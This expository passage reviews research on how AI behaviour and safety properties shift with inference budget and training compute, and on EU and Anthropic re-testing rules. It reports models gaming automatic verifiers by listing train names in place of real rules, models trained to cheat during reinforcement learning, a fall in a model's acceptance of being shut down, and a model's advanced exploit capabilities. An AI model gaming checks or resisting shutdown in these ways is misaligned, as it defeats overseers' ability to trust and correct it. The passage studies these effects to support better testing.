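Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, studied how to choose N. One of their tests is a simulation with 24 possible answers. Sixteen are ordinary answers that together make up 96% of draws and have success rates of 55–85%. The other eight succeed only 5–25% of the time, but the scoring program adds 0.65 to their scores. The values below follow from these settings.

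| N | Average score | Average success rate | Chance of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 68% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.83 | 75% | 12% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 73% | 18% |
| 64 | 0.87 | 56% | 48% |
| 256 | 0.89 | 29% | 92% |

Schweisthal and colleagues considered values of N that were powers of two up to 256, and N = 8 has the highest success rate. The score keeps rising beyond N = 8, so a developer who watched only the score would keep increasing N. Even at N = 8, a bad answer is three times as likely as with a single draw. If the safety property limits bad answers to 5%, N = 8 already violates it.

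In another test, Qwen3.5-4B answered school mathematics questions, and a reward model, OASST, chose among N of its answers. The best N was 1, and N = 256 lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, because Qwen3.5-4B was already good enough that the reward model's choices made it worse. With a different reward model, Skywork, N = 256 raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 3.1 points and that of a weaker model, Gemma-2-2B, by 23.7 points. A value of N that is safe for one pair of models therefore can't be assumed safe for another.

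Schweisthal and colleagues proposed two rules for choosing N when the developer knows the true result of only one answer per question. The first picks the N with the highest estimated success, while the second, more cautious rule keeps N = 1 unless the data strongly support an improvement. A rule's "harm rate" is the share of repeated experiments in which its chosen N did worse on average than N = 1. In the Qwen test with OASST, this rate was 73–77% for the first rule and 1–14% for the cautious one, depending on how they estimated success.

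"Harm" here means lost average performance, not danger to people. In the simulation, both rules usually selected N = 4 or N = 8 and had a harm rate of zero, although the chance of a bad answer at least doubled.

Best-of-N has one property that helps with safety. The user gets one of N ordinary draws, so if a model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction r of single draws, best-of-N gives one in at most a fraction Nr of cases, however bad the reward model is. Tests at a small budget can therefore bound the risk at a larger one, which is rarely possible, but they may need to be very large. To be 95% confident that the rate at N = 256 is below 1%, testers would need about 77,000 single draws without a dangerous answer.

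Longer reasoning has no comparable limit, because each new token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it. An answer that a model almost never gives immediately may be its usual answer after a thousand tokens of reasoning.

### Gradual drift or a change of strategy

When an average score changes with the budget, the model may be doing the same thing slightly better or worse, or it may have begun to do something else. The 13-point fall in Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance of being unplugged could come from a slight shift on every question or a complete reversal on some. The AISI results and the safety scores of Balaji and colleagues are averages, so they cannot distinguish these possibilities. For best-of-N, the question can be answered mathematically for a given model and reward model. The mixture of answers shifts by a limited amount as N grows, and the model could have given any of those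 answers in a single draw.

To detect a change of strategy in reasoning, researchers need to examine how the model reached its answers. For example, Gema and colleagues measured which facts the grade predictions depended on as well as how accurate they were. The predictions shifted from relying on study hours to relying on sleep and stress, which is a change of method, though apparently a gradual one.

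In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) devised a test that shows which method a model used for each answer. The model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and has to write a rule that distinguishes them, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An automatic checker accepts any rule that sorts these trains correctly, so a model can cheat by listing the eastbound trains by name. To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked the same answer again, since a list of names fails after the renaming while a real rule still works.

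The number of GPT-5 mini's answers that passed the checker by cheating rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. About 70% of the cheating at high effort was on the hardest quarter of tasks. Some of these answers were plain lists, while GPT-5 sometimes made a list look like a rule. Tests run only at low effort could have missed the problem, however many there were.

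This is the clearest evidence of a model with fixed parameters changing its strategy, because each of these answers is either a rule or a list. The experiment used only three effort settings, so it cannot show how abruptly cheating begins on a particular task. The cheating probably came from training, since models trained without reinforcement learning from automatic checkers never cheated in this way. Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of another model. The copy rewarded by the original checker learned to cheat, but the copy whose checker renamed the trains did not.

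Another approach is to ask the same question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's typical answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ. Suppose two models each get 80% of yes-or-no answers right. One always gets the same 20% of the questions wrong, so all of its error is bias. The other answers each question correctly in 80% of attempts, so variance makes up 80% of its squared error. A model that consistently adopted a bad strategy at a larger budget would err like the first, while one that only became erratic would err like the second.

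On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues take this as a sign that the failures of capable AI systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Inconsistent errors don't rule out a second strategy, though, because a model that cheats in half of its attempts at a question would also have high variance.

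The effect of longer reasoning also depends on what makes it longer. When Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, the longer ones were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. When they raised the reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent. Comparing a model's naturally long and short answers can therefore give the wrong prediction of what happens when a user raises the budget.

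## Capability jumps between AI models, and the rules for testing again

Sometimes a new AI model can do things that earlier models could hardly do. Such a jump resembles the change of program at a crossover, but it can have other causes. Regulators and developers have to allow for these jumps when they decide how much a model can grow or change before someone tests it again.

### Emergent abilities

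In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models gain some abilities suddenly as they grow. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition, an ability is emergent if models perform no better than chance until they reach a certain scale, and then much better. Examples include multi-step reasoning and some specialised coding tasks. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues also asked whether further scaling would produce more such abilities. If it does, tests of today's models may not show what larger ones can do.

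*Emergence* (2025) recounts a 2023 reply by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric and not from a fundamental change in how models behave. For example, if a task has 10 steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and the model earns credit only when every step is right, its expected score is p^10. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 then raises the score from about 11% to 60%.

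The table extends this to an invented series of models in which each tenfold increase in training compute halves the error rate per step.

| Training compute | Errors per step | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 20% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 60% |

The error rate falls steadily, but the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A researcher who gave the two smallest models 100 such tasks each would probably record a score of zero for both. Schaeffer and colleagues also recommended better statistics, since a larger test would reveal the smaller models' rare successes.

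The larger models in this example don't need a new strategy. All-or-nothing scoring can still be the right choice for safety, because an attack with ten necessary steps does its damage only if they all work. In the table, the chance that all ten work rises from 0.6% to 11% with one tenfold increase in compute, which is a real increase in danger. Developers could predict this increase only if they measured the steps separately instead of just recording complete successes.

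### What later work has settled

Du and colleagues disagreed that the metric explains everything. They suggested comparing models by pre-training loss instead of size or compute. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports their finding that on certain tasks an ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold, and that the threshold remains even with continuous metrics.

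*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different metric. Schaeffer and colleagues had removed the signs of emergence by changing the metric for only three tasks in one family of models. They had also found that most metrics in a large collection of tasks showed no emergence, but they counted emergence only when the gap between the best and worst scores was at least 100 times the median difference. A score that usually moved by one percentage point and once jumped by 80 would not have qualified.

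In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence for smooth change. They trained 255 models and examined MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that other researchers had described as unpredictable. Scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the test when they scored just the letter of the chosen answer, but 61% when they scored the letter together with the full text of the answer. The highest accuracy hardly changed between the two scoring methods.

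Held and colleagues then predicted accuracy in two stages. A smooth curve relates training compute to loss on the test, and an S-shaped curve relates that loss to accuracy. They fitted the second curve with the help of a larger model, and it also worked for three model families they had left out of the fitting.

This result can be reconciled with the tipping point because an S-shaped curve is nearly flat at first and then steep. Accuracy can stay near chance for a long time and still follow a predictable path. But it is hard to fit such a curve without results from models that have already reached the steep part, so the method may be better for explaining a jump than for predicting the first one of its kind. The 255 models were also small. Each was trained with at most 10^20 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a hundred-thousandth of the level at which the strictest EU rules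 begin.

Other researchers trace emergent abilities to a more general skill, learning from examples in the prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* describes their argument that this skill improves predictably with model size, and that training models to follow instructions helps larger ones more. Many apparently separate abilities could then improve together.

A sudden rise in a score is therefore weak evidence that the model's ability rose suddenly, at least until someone has tried a finer measure. It is still unknown whether every ability would grow smoothly under a good enough measure.

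### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced the language model Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find software weaknesses and its ability to exploit them.

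For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Some of the disagreement came from the tests. Several benchmarks were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them. Scoring can therefore hide a jump as well as create one. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

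The evidence on finding vulnerabilities is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder. The increase could come from a better program, a larger budget or both. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget, though it seems to raise fewer false alarms and to judge better which vulnerabilities are serious.

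The gain in exploitation may partly come from the length of the tasks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI found continued improvement on separate hacking challenges but a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. A modest rise in reliability at each step would produce this pattern, because the effect compounds over a long attack. On one simulated network, the April version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all 10. Ten attempts are too few to show that the other models could not complete the attack, since a model with a 10% chance of success would fail all ten about a third of the time.

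In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Mythos is not a break in the trend, given its greater size and the time since earlier models, and that the real break is the renewed ability to build larger models. Epoch AI's index cannot test this view because it tracks scores over time rather than against compute. A model can be months ahead of the trend over time and still score about as expected for its size.

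### Does a jump mean a new program?

Even a real jump is weak evidence that the bounded-optimal program has changed. Nobody knows how close a trained model comes to the best program for its budget, so the jump may only mean that training has produced a behaviour that was already possible in smaller models. Successive models also differ in data and training methods, not just compute, and a better method can cause a jump on an unchanged budget.

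A developer could also make the opposite mistake and look for new strategies only where scores had jumped. The best score does not jump when program B replaces program A, so the developer would miss that change.

Epoch AI summarises reports from Anthropic's partners that give some evidence of how Mythos Preview behaves. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers but said it had not found entirely new classes of vulnerability. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that it could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview often exploited a vulnerability to run arbitrary code, which earlier models could rarely do.

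Combining minor bugs comes closest to a new strategy, but a model that had only become more reliable at each step would also do this more often. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how successive models work on the same task. They could record which approaches each model tries and how often each step fails, or look for new mechanisms inside the network. Benchmark scores, vulnerability counts and partners' impressions are not a substitute for this comparison.

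Helff and colleagues' renaming test comes closer because it can distinguish a rule from a list of names. They found that some models cheated and others never did, but this difference probably came from how developers trained the models, not from the amount of compute used.

### The EU's threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to identify the models that need the closest scrutiny. It presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer's duties, listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, then include evaluating the model with adversarial testing, assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to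 impose fines since 2 August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes amendments that took effect in July 2026 but mentions no change to the threshold.

Compute is only the starting point for this classification. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its compute. The Commission can also apply the classification to a model below the threshold.

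The European Commission uses training compute because it combines a model's size with the amount of training data, and because developers can estimate it fairly easily, often before training starts (*Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission concedes that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" when discussing a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which helps to identify general-purpose models.

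The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. In July 2025 a brief from the think tank interface estimated that it would cover about 33 models. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice was written on the expectation that its safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies at a time, though one company can have several such models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

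A low compute threshold mainly brings more models under the rules, which makes more work for developers but does not leave dangerous models untested. For a safety property that might fail at a larger compute budget, what happens after a model crosses the threshold matters more. Models trained with 10^26 and 10^27 operations are both above it, so the threshold alone gives no reason to test again between those levels.

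Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pre-training run. Anything the developer does to the model afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The developer must assess serious risks continuously during the lifecycle, and may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The early and April versions of Mythos Preview would therefore count as stages of one model, and the developer would have to keep assessing that model even if a test of the early version was reassuring.

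The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats evaluation as an essential part of a model's whole lifecycle. According to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*, companies that follow the Code carry out lighter evaluations at trigger points and review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months.

### When someone else changes the model

Different rules apply when another company modifies a model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, that company takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model in the high-risk class and a third of 10^23 for any other, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines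 published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The Commission deliberately set the limit high so that most companies that adapt a model avoid the paperwork. This is a reasonable way to divide legal duties, but it would be a poor guide to whether old safety tests still apply, because a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal. For example, Khalifa and colleagues needed only a small set of worked examples to prepare two models to cheat during reinforcement learning. That training presumably used far less than a third of the compute used to build the models.

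The Act's 10^25 threshold counts only the computation used for training, so raising a model's token limit a hundredfold at inference does not change its legal classification. The broader duty to assess risks continuously could still lead a developer to test at higher limits.

### Anthropic's change of trigger

Anthropic used to tie its own tests to a multiple of compute. From October 2024, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of improvements made after the main training. Effective compute counts greater efficiency as extra compute, so using three times the compute with methods three times as efficient is a ninefold increase.

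The original 2023 policy also called for a sixfold buffer between the model under test and a dangerous level of capability. According to the October 2024 entry in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer, because it lacked techniques for confidently predicting what a model with more compute could do. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might later need quantitative predictions.

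Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, the company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Between reports, it also publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that the risks of the model sabotaging important work or automating research significantly exceed those of the models already analysed. The policy does not use a multiple of compute to trigger a new analysis.

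This approach can respond to a jump that comes from better data or methods, which a count of operations would miss, but it requires more judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. For that reason, it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

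A developer also has to test a model to learn whether it is significantly more capable, and the result depends on the test. Small token limits can hide the gains of newer models, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at the same token limits, across a wide range of limits.

### Is a fixed multiple a sound margin?

A fixed multiple works well if behaviour changes smoothly and at a known rate. In the earlier example of a program that chooses how long to think, making the machine four times as fast adds ln 4, or about 1.4, units of computing, whatever the starting speed. Suppose the limit is again 4 units, and a developer measures 2.3 at speed 1. The program will use 3.7 units on a machine four times as fast, which is within the limit, but 4.1 on one six times as fast. The developer can calculate the buffer from a single measurement and the shape of the curve.

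For tasks with many steps, the success rate per step can play the same part. In the table of ten-step tasks, a fourfold increase in compute multiplies the error rate per step by about 0.66, so a model that fails 20% of steps would go from completing 11% of tasks to 24%. This is a large change, but a developer who knew the trend in the error rate could set a margin for it.

Programs A and B show no such trend. A is best up to speed 3 and never causes the harm, so its measured rate of harm is zero at both speed 1 and speed 2.9. A remains the best program through a threefold increase from speed 1, a 1.5-fold increase from speed 2, and an increase of only about 3% from speed 2.9, so no fixed multiple above 1 is safe from every starting speed. A developer cannot tell from A's results alone how near the crossover is, and one who tested at speed 1 and planned the next test at speed 4 could run B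 untested at any speed between 3 and 4.

Smaller multiples shorten the range over which an untested program might run, but they require more tests. Covering a thousandfold increase in compute takes 5 further tests at fourfold intervals and 73 at 10% intervals. Even at 10% intervals, the crossover would fall in the gap between a test at speed 2.9 and the next at 3.19. The gap does no harm if the developer tests each new program before using it, but treating the multiple as permission to skip that test is risky.

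Different safety properties may also need different multiples. In the models that Held and colleagues trained, risky behaviours involving capability and influence increased with compute during pre-training, while adversarial ones did not. Rankings can also change. In models trained on one of their three datasets, performance was initially worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English, but this reversed at about 6 × 10^19 operations. A test at one scale would not have shown the reversal, but researchers could locate it by fitting a trend to each dialect's results. The same method could find some crossovers between strategies, if researchers already knew both strategies and could measure each at smaller scales.

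The multiple of effective compute is also hard to measure, because the effect of a better method can depend on scale. Switching from LSTMs to transformers, for instance, would count as an eightfold increase in effective compute at one level of error and a 29-fold increase at a lower one.

Testing again when capability rises, rather than when compute does, avoids that calculation but would still miss the crossover. The best program's score hardly changes around the crossover, so nobody would call B significantly more capable than A at that point. Tests at fixed dates would eventually include B, however little the score had changed, but with reports three to six months apart, B could have been in use for months by then.
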